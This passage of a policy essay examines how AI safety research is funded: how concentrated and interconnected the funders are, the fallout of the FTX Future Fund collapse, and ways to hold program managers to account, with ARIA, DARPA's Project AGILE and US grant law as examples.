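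Depending on one donor puts a group at risk even if the donor chose it fairly. The donor may lose a fortune, take up another cause, or dislike something the group publishes. A group that knows this may withhold criticism of the donor.

### Who pays for AI safety research

The November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists thirteen private funders. Its estimates add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, slightly higher than the mid-year estimates.

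| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | 3% |
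| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | 3% |

Coefficient's share was 72% in 2025. It should fall this year even though Coefficient expects to more than double its giving, because the OpenAI Foundation is starting to give and several other funders are growing faster. These shares are rough because Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, which may include work outside AI, and the grants it had listed or announced by November came to a little over $500 million.

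Some of the funders share a donor. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. SFF had previously run its rounds for Jaan Tallinn alone. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone Commons, so a group that Coefficient turns down may next apply to a funder that he also supports.

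People whom funders don't already know have trouble getting much of this money. Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grants through their own research, and Macroscopic does not answer most proposals. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. The OpenAI Foundation has published no way to apply for AI safety work. Together these five expect to give 89% of the 2026 total. Coefficient runs some open calls, so strangers can compete for more than 11% of the money, but getting most of it depends on a funder noticing them.

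The announcement *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicts that established funders will do well with large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks, but will miss many small projects and independent researchers. Its writers were launching a service for those researchers, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

### The same people in several places

JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. Michael Belinsky, who led that program, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and is one of fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed, advises Lundin's fund and is also a Lightcone Commons evaluator. The evaluators help distribute money from donors that include the Long-Term Future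 Fund.

Grantees can become funders too. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, $25.6 million over three years. This September Coefficient transferred its grant program for people moving into the field to BlueDot, so a grantee now chooses many of the newcomers.

SFF has started consulting a panel of nine outside organizations about grants whose benefits are in dispute. The four it has named include FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, which do safety work and may compete with some applicants for money. SFF says the panel's opinions are not binding, and that its own earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to veto grants.

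Because the thirteen funders share advisers, they provide fewer than thirteen independent opinions, and an applicant may face the same judge at two of them. These overlaps don't show favoritism, since few people know the field well enough to judge it and most of them have worked with one another.

### Money from AI companies and their staff

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team that makes its AI safety grants. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in safety grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Because the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, a study that badly damaged confidence in the company's products could shrink the foundation's budget. This gives its staff a reason to prefer other studies, even if nobody at the company asks them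 to.

Other companies give directly. In October Nvidia promised, over five years, computing power that it values at $250 million for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. AI companies also contribute to the UK government's Alignment Project. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million to safety research but excludes start-ups that sell AI training data, presumably because they compete with Mercor.

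The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, began a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. An independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. When Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, and researchers lost the protection of an outside administrator.

Employees give as individuals, and the company does not choose where their gifts go. One reader of *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, commented that it had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares so they could donate quickly. But a donor who still holds shares has a financial interest in the company, and many employees also share its view of which safety problems matter.

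Some funders limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Coefficient announced in October that when it invests in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate its stake to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

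Company influence over topics would matter even if every study were honest. Delaney and colleagues found that 63% of the safety papers from three leading companies were about human feedback or interpretability. They point out that outside funders could waste money duplicating this work, and would ideally fund different research. A company that helps choose outside research topics may steer them toward the questions its own staff already study.

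### One school of thought

Several of these funders grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they will do the most good. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, described Moskovitz's foundation as closely affiliated with the movement. He explained that the movement's reasoning can lead members to fund protection against speculative future catastrophes instead of work on current problems. Critics say followers of a narrow school of thought are deciding what counts as AI safety. An able researcher who studies harms that AI systems already cause may find few of these funders interested.

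Open applications alone do not keep a small network from controlling the money. In September Coefficient began Project Tailwind, a call for people who want to start AI safety organizations, with awards from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so new people can apply, but only with ideas about the dangers it already worries about.

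The usual defense of concentrated funding is that few others were willing to pay. The July edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* supports this, reporting that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newcomers. Since then, the German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, which would add at most about 1% a year to the total.

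The movement's donors hold most of the money because other people have shown little interest, and it is unfair to blame the donors for that. But they still choose whom to fund, and a donor who pays for more than half of a field can afford to support a few competent people who think the donor is worried about the wrong thing.

### What happened when the FTX Future Fund collapsed

In 2022 many groups suddenly lost a donor, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of its money. The fund started that February and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million across 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). AI safety was one of several causes it supported.

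FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The FTX Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, according to Reynolds (2022), *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. The staff wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had already committed.

How badly a group suffered depended largely on how much of its grant it had spent and who else supported it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had received a $1.25 million grant. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the money aside. It had spent little of the grant, and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 ARC had returned the money, less legal and administrative costs.

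Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs Lightcone Commons, had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It had to ask its two biggest remaining funders, Open Philanthropy and SFF, for money to pay back FTX's creditors, and Open Philanthropy declined.

Groups outside AI safety had similar experiences. The news organization ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, but the payments due in 2023 and 2024 went on hold. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, lost nothing because its trustees had turned down the Future Fund's offer after checking the donor.

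A bankrupt company's estate can also sue to recover money the company gave away (known as clawback), so even grants FTX had paid up front were at risk. The deadline for such claims has since passed, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though its author, who is not a lawyer, was less sure about large grantees outside the United States.

### What a reviewer's closeness is worth

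A funder worried about favoritism might bar anyone with ties to an applicant from judging the application. The economist Danielle Li studied what this would cost at NIH. In a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, she begins with a simple model. A committee wants to fund an application only if its expected quality is above some level U. A reviewer who works in the applicant's area judges the quality more accurately, but also gains a personal benefit, B, from seeing that area funded. The reviewer therefore recommends the application whenever

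expected quality > U − B

If U is 7 and B is 0.5, the reviewer recommends anything above 6.5. The committee funds a few applications between 6.5 and 7 that it would have preferred to reject, but it makes fewer mistakes about the rest. The committee does better by following the reviewer as long as B is small. Once B is too large, the committee learns nothing useful from the recommendation and ignores it.

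To measure the two effects, Li linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that reviewed them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones.

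Li could judge the rejected NIH applications, which nobody has done for ARPA-E. NIH expects so much preliminary work that scientists often publish the proposed research even without the grant. She matched application titles to papers that the applicants published too soon afterward for the grant to have paid for them.

NIH committees favored applicants who were close to their members. Each additional close permanent committee member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees with close members were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. If NIH had treated close applicants like strangers, the quality of the research it funded, measured by publications and citations, would have fallen by 2% to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes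 that the benefits of expertise "weakly" outweigh the costs of bias.

So banning all ties has a downside, but a modest one. It might be larger in AI safety, where there are few independent experts to replace the ones a ban removes. On the other hand, Li's reviewers sat on committees with dozens of members, who could outvote a biased colleague. A program manager who decides alone has no such check. Her study also measured how closely reviewers' subjects matched applicants', so it isn't evidence for letting people judge their friends, their employer or a company whose shares they own.

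Li found favoritism, while experts in an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues were harsher on work close to their own. The results may differ because the reviewers in the experiment scored alone and did not know who the applicants were. Hiding applicants' names may remove some of the favoritism while keeping the expertise, though reviewers in a field this small may still recognize some applicants.

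Li's estimate also leaves out the effect on people who never apply. She told the American Economic Association in *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that a student from a minority or a rural institution who sees a "very clubby" field might decide not to enter it. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li says that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their research and applications. A funder could then see a weak pool of outside applicants and wrongly conclude that its own network had all the talent.

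### Three measures a funder can compute

The first-time share is the fraction of a funder's yearly grant money that goes to people or groups it has never supported before. If $1.5 million of a $10 million budget goes to new grantees, the share is 15%.

A funder should compute this share in dollars, because counting grants can be misleading. BlueDot has made about 1,250 grants this year and Coefficient's two main public lists show 88, but BlueDot accounts for less than 1% of the field's money. It also helps to check whether a grantee is new to the field or only new to the funder. *Announcing Trace* introduced a public database of earlier grants, which by November covered $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders.

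The tied share is the share of money that goes to applicants with ties to the people deciding. The funder first has to define a tie, such as a shared employer, a joint paper, a family relationship, or a seat on the applicant's board within the past five years. The Future Fund, for example, had awarded $160 million by September 2022, according to Kahn, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview. He described both as close to the fund's leaders, two of whom were advisers to Longview. These two awards alone made up 18% of the money.

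In a small field, the best applicants will often know the funder, so a high share of grants going to people with ties to it doesn't prove favoritism. Suppose a funder accepts 12 of 20 applicants with ties (60%) and 18 of 180 without (10%). It could send outside reviewers a sample of work from both groups of grantees, with the names removed. If the work of the grantees with ties is clearly worse, the funder has been holding them to a lower standard.

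The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated something is, and competition regulators use it to study markets. To compute it, square each funder's share of the money and add the squares. For a field with four funders holding 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%:

0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42

One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. Here 1 / 0.42 is about 2.4, so this field of four funders is about as concentrated as a field of two or three equal-sized funders.

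By the bulletin's figures, the index for outside AI safety funding was about 0.54 in 2025, equivalent to 1.8 funders of equal size, and should fall to about 0.33 in 2026, equivalent to 3. Counting Moskovitz's gifts to SFF and Lightcone Commons together with Coefficient's money raises the 2026 index only to about 0.35.

The index treats funders as independent even if they all ask the same advisers. A funder can partly make up for this by applying the same formula to its own grants, divided by research approach. A program that puts 60% of its money into monitoring AI models, 20% into interpretability and 10% into each of two other approaches also scores 0.42, however many groups it supports.

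### Comparing the remedies

Recusal rules work best against capture by grantees. Li's results suggest that these rules should depend on the type of tie. Someone with a financial, family or employment tie to an applicant would take no part. Someone who merely works on the same questions could write a signed review that declares the connection, but would not vote. The funder would keep most of the reviewer's information while reducing the reviewer's power to act on a preference.

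Having managers step aside when they have ties to an applicant only works if someone without ties can take over. Suppose a funder has three managers, each with ties to half of the applicants. If their ties are unrelated, all three will have to step aside for about one applicant in eight. If all three come from the same circle, that share could be as high as one in two.

Hiring program managers with opposed views reduces insularity, but each needs a separate budget, because a manager who needs the others' consent will end up proposing what the others already like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tried something similar this year by splitting its main round into three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness. The Freedom track received $31 million, against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million, while the Main track received $13 million. Some of this may reflect the arrival of Moskovitz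 as a second donor, but the result suggests that a single ranking can hide how much support there is for another view.

Manifund's regranters can back someone before a large funder will. In 2023, four of them gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. It later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient. A few successes like this don't prove the program's value, just as the ARPANET doesn't prove that IPTO chose well, although Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites this one as proof and argues that a few are enough.

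Open calls find people whom no manager has met. When grantmaking.ai held one this year, it received 581 applications for a $1 million pool. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 projects, at about $30,000 each. So at least some good applicants were out of the established funders' reach or still waiting for their answers. An open call takes a lot of reading and, like DARPA's first broad call in the 1980s, may do little to change who wins the large awards. A funder could reserve perhaps a fifth of its budget for open calls and award the rest by invitation.

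Keeping donors out of selection decisions makes it harder for companies to control the funding. A company would pay in advance into a fund with several donors and would have no seat on the selection panel and no right to see results before publication. It could still decline to give again, so the fund should be able to continue without its money.

Donors do not always accept such limits. SFF's outside evaluators recommend grants, but its staff admitted that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund this year never went forward. In October SFF also withdrew the rest of a grant to one researcher because of public statements it called objectionable. Other grantees will notice that they can lose funding for what they say in public, even though a donor may have good reasons for withdrawing it.

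None of these remedies removes the dependence on one donor, and a simple cap would cut the field's funding substantially. The other funders expect to give about $852 million in 2026. If Coefficient limited itself to 40% of the field's outside money, it could give only $568 million and would have to hold back $432 million that it now plans to spend.

Bringing in other donors is better than holding money back. A large funder can pay for a reserve that would keep a group going for six months, as ARC's other supporters did informally after FTX failed. It can also make part of an award conditional on the group finding a second donor. Tallinn did this for a whole round when he offered Lightcone Commons $10 million if others matched it. Such conditions reduce dependence only if they attract money that the second donor would not have given to the same groups anyway.

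## Holding program managers to account after they decide

A funder can hold a program manager to account for spending or for results. An auditor can check within months whether the manager spent the money on what the funder approved, but it may take ten years before anyone can tell whether the research was worth paying for.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which was inspired by ARPA, has passed the first kind of check. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the country's chief public auditor found the accounts accurate and the spending in line with what Parliament intended. His audit cost £70,000, or about 5 pence for every £100 ARIA spent. The accounts even disclose £20,492 of payments that brought ARIA nothing in return. The auditor gave no opinion on the quality of the research, because judging it is not part of his job.

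Results can take longer to appear than a program manager's fixed term. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, gave members of Parliament the example of mRNA technology, which DARPA funded, at a hearing published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). The first evidence that the technology could be useful in immunology came a few years in, and its great value appeared about a decade in, during the pandemic.

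Most ambitious research fails. The law that created ARIA lets it favor work with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, told MPs that the agency should start a program only if that program's success would justify the whole agency, even if everything else failed. A funder that punished managers for every failure would be punishing them for taking the risks their job requires.

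### Project AGILE

Tolerating failure without checking anything else is dangerous too. In 1961, a year before Licklider arrived, ARPA began Project AGILE, a set of research programs to help fight insurgents in Southeast Asia. The work included flamethrowers, the rifle that became the M-16, rations, communications, surveillance, defoliation and psychological warfare, according to DARPA's *Project Agile*.

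AGILE was secret. Windham and Van Atta write that ARPA's directors knew little about it because William Godel, the deputy director who had proposed it, ran it as "his own covert operations shop." They call much of the work naive, poorly managed, amateurish and hardly scientific. Stephen Lukasik, who later directed the agency, thought AGILE "an embarrassment" and closed it, moving parts of it into a new office. By DARPA's dates, it had lasted 13 years.

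Godel and Licklider had similar freedom at ARPA at the same time. But Licklider had to persuade the agency's director, his groups showed each other their work, and people outside the office could use the machines they built. Secrecy protected Godel from these checks. Windham and Van Atta's account of AGILE is brief and serves mainly as a contrast with the DARPA they admire, so it can't show how much better the program would have been with more oversight.

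AGILE did have a memorable success in the M-16, which the US armed forces still use, according to Defense Media Network's *DARPA*. If a badly run program can produce a famous result, a funder can't rely on such results to tell whether a program is run well.

### How luck affects a manager's record

Suppose a manager makes 20 grants, and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that none succeeds is

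(1 − 0.10)²⁰ = 0.12

so a manager who chooses well has a 12% chance of having nothing to show, by luck alone. The table gives the same figure for other success rates and numbers of grants.

| True success rate | No success in 10 grants | No success in 20 grants | No success in 50 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | Almost never |

Suppose half of a funder's managers are good, with a 10% success rate per grant, and half are poor, with 5%. If the funder dismissed everyone who had no success after 20 grants, it would lose 12% of its good managers and keep 64% of the poor ones. With ten managers, all of them good, there would still be a 73% chance that at least one had no success after 20 grants.

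A longer record would help. With 200 grants per manager and a pass mark of 15 successes, the funder would misjudge fewer than one in ten managers of either kind. But few managers make 200 large grants in a career, let alone in one term.

The calculation also assumes that grants succeed or fail independently, but grants in one program often depend on the same idea. If all 20 groups are pursuing an approach that has a 10% chance of working, the chance of no success is at least 90%. A program is therefore close to a single bet, and its outcome is very weak evidence about the manager. The funder has to judge what the manager knew, expected and did at the time, which requires a record made before the results came in.

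### A thesis published before the money is spent

The first such record is a program thesis, a written statement of what the program will try to do and why it might work. ARIA's program managers, whom it calls program directors, publish a thesis as soon as they have one, and anyone can comment through an online form. Gur told the MPs that comments on a program about cooling the climate led its director to change it quite a bit. The director limited what applicants could propose and added a committee of outside experts to monitor the work.

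A thesis can also help a manager defend an unpopular choice. Gur recalled an outside reviewer asking how ARIA could fail to fund the best person in the field. The program director answered that a postdoc's idea was much closer to what the program needed, and chose the postdoc. Anyone can check that argument against the thesis, which would not be possible if the director had only a private feeling that the postdoc was brilliant.

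Public accountability takes time and sometimes brings abuse. Clifford said the public reaction to the climate program was quite unpleasant for ARIA's staff. They responded by publishing more, including the projects' proposals and contracts.

The easiest way for a program manager to avoid being held to a thesis is to make it so vague that no result could count against it. For example, "Understanding AI systems will make them safer" would cover almost any project. By contrast, "Methods that find planted faults in small models will also find them in models 100 times larger" could prove false, and a funder can check it after two years. The manager should be free to revise the thesis, since ARIA expects parts of its own to become outdated within three to five years, but the old version should stay public with its date. The manager keeps their discretion because they still write the thesis and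 choose the grants.

### Forecasts recorded with each grant

A manager can also write down probabilities for what they expect from each grant. Coefficient Giving's staff have done this for years, and they score the predictions when they come due. For a grant on detecting faults in AI-written code, a manager might predict a 70% chance that the grantee will have a working detector within a year, a 40% chance that it will work on another company's model, and a 10% chance that a company will adopt it.

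A funder can judge a manager by forecasts much sooner than by successes, because there are more forecasts and most concern events in the next year or two. A manager who makes five forecasts on each of 20 grants makes 100 in total. If the manager gave 40 of them a 70% chance, about 28 should come true. Luck could easily make that 25 or 31, but if only 16 came true, the manager was almost certainly overconfident.

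ARIA already makes forecasts of its spending that can be checked. In January it forecast that it would spend about £150 million for the year, plus or minus £15 million, and it spent £152.3 million. Research is much harder to predict than a budget, but a research forecast can also include a number, a date, and a result that someone can check.

Recording the forecasts might take an hour per grant, and checking them somewhat longer. A manager can game them by predicting trivial things, such as that the group will publish a paper, or by judging the results generously. Somebody else should therefore choose a few of the questions and judge all of the answers. Managers keep their discretion as long as the funder accepts low probabilities of success. If it began to expect at least 50% on every grant, they would stop funding long shots.

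### A superior who can end the program

A superior who can end a program but not choose its grants can stop another program like AGILE without becoming a second program manager. To end a program, the superior only needs to know that its thesis has failed or that nobody can explain what it is doing. Choosing grants takes the detailed knowledge that the funder hired the manager for.

Lukasik used this power on AGILE. Heilmeier used it on the speech program, and people still disagree about whether he was right. ARIA gives the superior more control. Gur approved every major award, and he expected to turn down at least one of the six or seven programs due for approval over the following six months. The board above him debates how much risk to take and stays out of individual projects.

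Managers can use the same power within their own programs. ARIA's directors review their projects every quarter and rate them red, amber or green. Within six months, Suraj Bramhavar, the first to launch a program, decided that two of his projects weren't what he had thought, and ARIA moved to close them. Larger funders can be much slower. ITPro's *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* reports that UK Research and Innovation, the country's largest public research funder, canceled its airborne laboratory five years after deciding to upgrade it, when it had already spent £46 million of the £49 million budget.

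Holding program managers to account this way mainly demands their superior's attention. Gur said that he and his 16 program directors could sit around a table and explain any project in the agency. That gets harder as a funder grows, and ARIA now supports more than 200 teams. This year it listed "portfolio management too passive" among its top risks for the first time, and it has introduced annual reviews of each program.

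Managers can game these reviews by rating everything green, which is why Gur deliberately celebrated red ratings. Superiors can also cheat by threatening to close a program unless a favorite group gets a grant, which lets them choose grants indirectly. They should therefore have to give written reasons for closing anything.

Members of the climate program's outside committee can see all the project information and voice concerns in public at any time without permission, but they can't stop the work. Gur thought a committee with a veto would settle on the safest choices. A committee with full access and the freedom to speak publicly could suit AI safety research that a funder has to keep partly secret, such as work on how to defeat a model's safeguards. AGILE had nobody outside the program who could both see the work and talk about it.

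### Published reasons and retrospectives

Several AI safety funders have publicly explained their grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, published its managers' reasons for many of its awards, particularly in its earlier years. These write-ups let rejected applicants see what the fund valued and let other researchers object.

Explaining grant decisions in writing takes time, which matters most for small grants. If each write-up took two hours, a manager making 20 grants a year would spend about a week a year on them. Write-ups for all of the fund's roughly 820 grants would have taken about 1,640 hours, close to a year's work for one person. A funder could write a full explanation for large or disputed awards and a few sentences for the rest.

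A manager's published reasons may not be the real ones, since a manager who funded a friend can always find something good to say about the project. The write-up is harder to fake if the manager must disclose any ties to the applicant and the most serious objection a reviewer raised. Publication can also make managers timid, because an unusual grant looks worse in print than a conventional one. Publishing after a year, when the funded group has had time to do some work, would reduce that pressure and help with sensitive research.

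Retrospectives have a different weakness, since funders tend to write about what worked, as Manifund did with the research group Timaeus. Even if each of a funder's grants had only a 2% chance of success, it would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 grants, so one good story is almost no evidence about its judgment.

A useful retrospective would list every grant and what the manager expected from it at the time. It should also include facts that the funder would rather not publish, as EA Funds did when it admitted that applicants had waited too long. The outside evaluation of EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund is due in early 2027, which is too soon to judge the research, so it will mostly have to assess how the fund makes decisions.

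### What Parliament asks ARIA

ARIA shows the limits politicians face in holding this kind of funder to account. The government approved a single business case for the whole agency, so ARIA doesn't need permission for each program. When it draws money, its finance staff talk to the department's finance staff, and nobody reviews the science. ARIA is also exempt from freedom of information requests. Gur said the exemption was no license for secrecy, and ARIA does publish a lot, but much of this is voluntary, and a later chief executive could end it.

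MPs and members of the House of Lords have mostly asked about things they can count, such as where the money goes. At the 2025 hearing, one MP asked why over half of it went to London and the south-east, and another asked why her region, the West Midlands, got 0.8%. This May, asked in a parliamentary question about money going to companies abroad, the minister replied that more than 80% goes to British teams (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2026). In September, after pressure from the Lords over ARIA's partnerships with US investors, its new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, said that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility" (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026).

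These are fair questions about public money, but a program director who expects them has a reason to spread grants around the country, whether or not that produces better research. ARIA has already set diversity targets for the period when directors are designing programs. Six of last year's eight new programs met the gender target, and three met the geography target.

When the MPs asked about failure, Gur answered that the only failure, for him, was to see something going wrong and not act. This is a good attitude for a research manager, but it gave the committee nothing to check. Published forecasts would have let them ask which programs were behind and what ARIA had done about it.

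The committee was most effective on conflicts of interest. Kit Malthouse, one of its members, asked what would stop a program director from leaving to join an organization they had funded. ARIA was still writing that policy, and Gur said he planned to have it ready for a board meeting in about four weeks. This September the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the minister for AI about Clifford, who had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain ARIA's chair. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA funds AI safety research, and the person who leads its oversight now works for an AI company. Clifford's board doesn't choose projects, which limits the danger, but he sees how the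 agency is performing and helps set its direction.

### Reviewing the whole portfolio

A funder with hundreds of grants can learn more from its whole record than from any one manager's. The US defense department is trying to do this for its own research organizations. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of its nearly 90 laboratories and research centers. According to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*, the reviewers collected more than 200 submissions, visited 30 sites and consulted an independent panel. They found no case for merging or closing laboratories, and made 14 recommendations.

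The department has since announced that it will act on one of them by designing new measures of performance and effectiveness. In the announcement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it says that activity counts and spending rates are useful for financial oversight but don't show what a whole portfolio has achieved. It plans different measures for different kinds of organization, because a medical laboratory and a weapons center shouldn't be judged by the same ones. It wants measures that outsiders can verify and that track progress over the long periods research needs. It will test them on a few organizations first.

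These principles are sensible, but the department has yet to show what the measures will be. The results an auditor can verify this year are seldom the ones that matter in ten years. The plan also covers the department's in-house laboratories and affiliated research centers, so it isn't a system for judging DARPA's program managers.

Such measures can fall for reasons that managers don't control. According to the review, the department's main laboratories had lost about 14% of their staff, partly because of a hiring freeze and a program that encouraged people to resign. Those losses could lower the laboratories' results over the next few years. Measures of a safety funder's portfolio would have the same problem if, for example, an AI company cut off the grantees' access to its models.

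A small AI safety funder could ask three outsiders with different views to spend a week reviewing its whole portfolio every two or three years. They would look for dangers it had ignored, projects that should have ended, and managers whose forecasts were consistently wrong. The funder could game this by choosing friendly reviewers, so someone else should choose at least one of them. Managers would still be free to use their own judgment as long as the reviewers couldn't reopen individual grants.

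### Comparing a manager's grants with others

None of these checks shows whether the manager chose better than a panel or a lottery would have. To find out, a funder has to make some grants another way and compare the results. Britain's Metascience Unit has awarded some grants partly at random. A safety funder could have someone other than the manager list acceptable proposals, let the manager pick most of the winners, and draw the rest at random.

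Luck again makes the comparison difficult. Suppose each of the manager's grants has a 10% chance of success and each random one has a 5% chance. With 20 grants in each set, the random set would do as well or better 39% of the time. The funder needs to compare a more common outcome, such as whether independent researchers could reproduce a project's main finding. If they could do so for half of the manager's projects and 30% of the random ones, about 100 projects in each set would usually be enough to show the difference.

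The manager gives up control of part of the budget but keeps full discretion over the rest. The people judging the results shouldn't know who chose which projects. Even then, a manager who wants to win the comparison could spend more time helping their own picks, so better results might come from that help rather than from better choices.

Few AI safety funders make 200 similar grants, but they could pool their records if they agreed on what to measure. They could start by tracking proposals that nearly won. This year grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed 91 applications and had money for 33. Following the other 58 would take a few emails a year, although comparing them with the 33 winners would be imperfect because some will find money elsewhere and the winners were probably a little stronger to begin with.

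## Choosing a legal form that leaves room for discretion

Suppose a US official with a safety research budget has spent months visiting laboratories and wants to give one university group $10 million over five years. The group studies whether monitoring programs can catch AI models that hide faults in the code they write. Licklider would have telephoned the lead researcher, agreed on an outline and waited for the proposal. An official today must first choose the type of agreement, because it determines whether other groups must be allowed to compete for the money, who reviews the work, and how easily a later official can end the funding.

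### Contracts, grants and cooperative agreements

Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency signs a contract when it is buying something for its own use and makes a grant when it is supporting work for the public's benefit. If it expects to be substantially involved in that work, it signs a cooperative agreement instead. A monitor that the agency will run on its own software calls for a contract. A published study of monitors in general calls for a grant, or a cooperative agreement if the official plans to visit every month and help redirect the experiments. Many safety projects fall between these cases, which leaves the official some choice.

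A contract is the hardest way to pay a group the official has already chosen, because the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires open competition. Two exceptions might help. An agency can buy from a single source that has offered it a unique research idea unprompted, and it can limit competition to preserve an essential research capability at a university or nonprofit. The official must justify the exception in writing and get someone else's approval. Rivals can then protest to the Government Accountability Office.

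Grants leave more room for discretion. The 1977 Act encourages competition for them without requiring it, and the government-wide grant rules require agencies to review proposals on their merits but let each agency design the review. Some agencies can therefore award a grant to one group without competition. The Defense Department usually can't, because another law bars it from making research grants to universities without competition, so DARPA could not start a second Project MAC today with a few conversations and a proposal that only one person reviewed.

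The broad agency announcement, which grew out of DARPA's troubles in the 1980s, is the usual way around this. It legally counts as open competition if the agency asks for research proposals on a general subject and has them scientifically reviewed. The reviewers can be government scientists, who judge each proposal separately because the approaches may have little in common. So the official can publish a call on monitoring AI-written code, encourage the favored group to apply, and fund that group if its proposal is good. Other groups will apply too, and one of them may be better.

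Other agencies have less freedom. Congress requires NIH to have experts review its research grants. The NSF's merit review rests more on its own policy, so the agency can allow exceptions. Its program officers can award small exploratory grants without outside review. These grants succeeded the ones Wagner and Alexander studied. Under the NSF's 2024 guide, each grant could be at most $300,000 over two years, so it would take 34 of them to match the $10 million award.

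### Advice and conflicts of interest

Roberts tried out ideas on his principal investigators and had them help review bids for the speech program. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 would constrain an official who did this now. If an agency sets up a group that includes outsiders and asks it for collective advice, the group generally needs a charter, a balanced membership and public notice of its meetings. The agency can close a meeting that discusses proposals, but these requirements still apply.

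Under the Act, an official can still ask ten researchers for their individual opinions. This is slower than having dinner with all of them, but separate written reviews suit AI safety better. Confidentiality rules also bar the official from showing one applicant's unpublished proposal to another.

Ethics law is stricter. Officials commit a federal crime if they take part in a decision that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer, or an organization with which they are discussing a job. They also normally step aside for a year from decisions about a former employer. Under these rules, Licklider could still have gone to MIT after funding it, as long as he stopped handling MIT's awards before he discussed the job. He would then have needed special permission to lobby ARPA about an award he had handled.

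New managers who own shares in an AI developer are the awkward cases for AI safety. The tax code lets federal employees who must sell apply to postpone the capital gains tax, but part-time advisers, whom the government calls special government employees, don't qualify. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell quickly.

### Other transactions and special hiring powers

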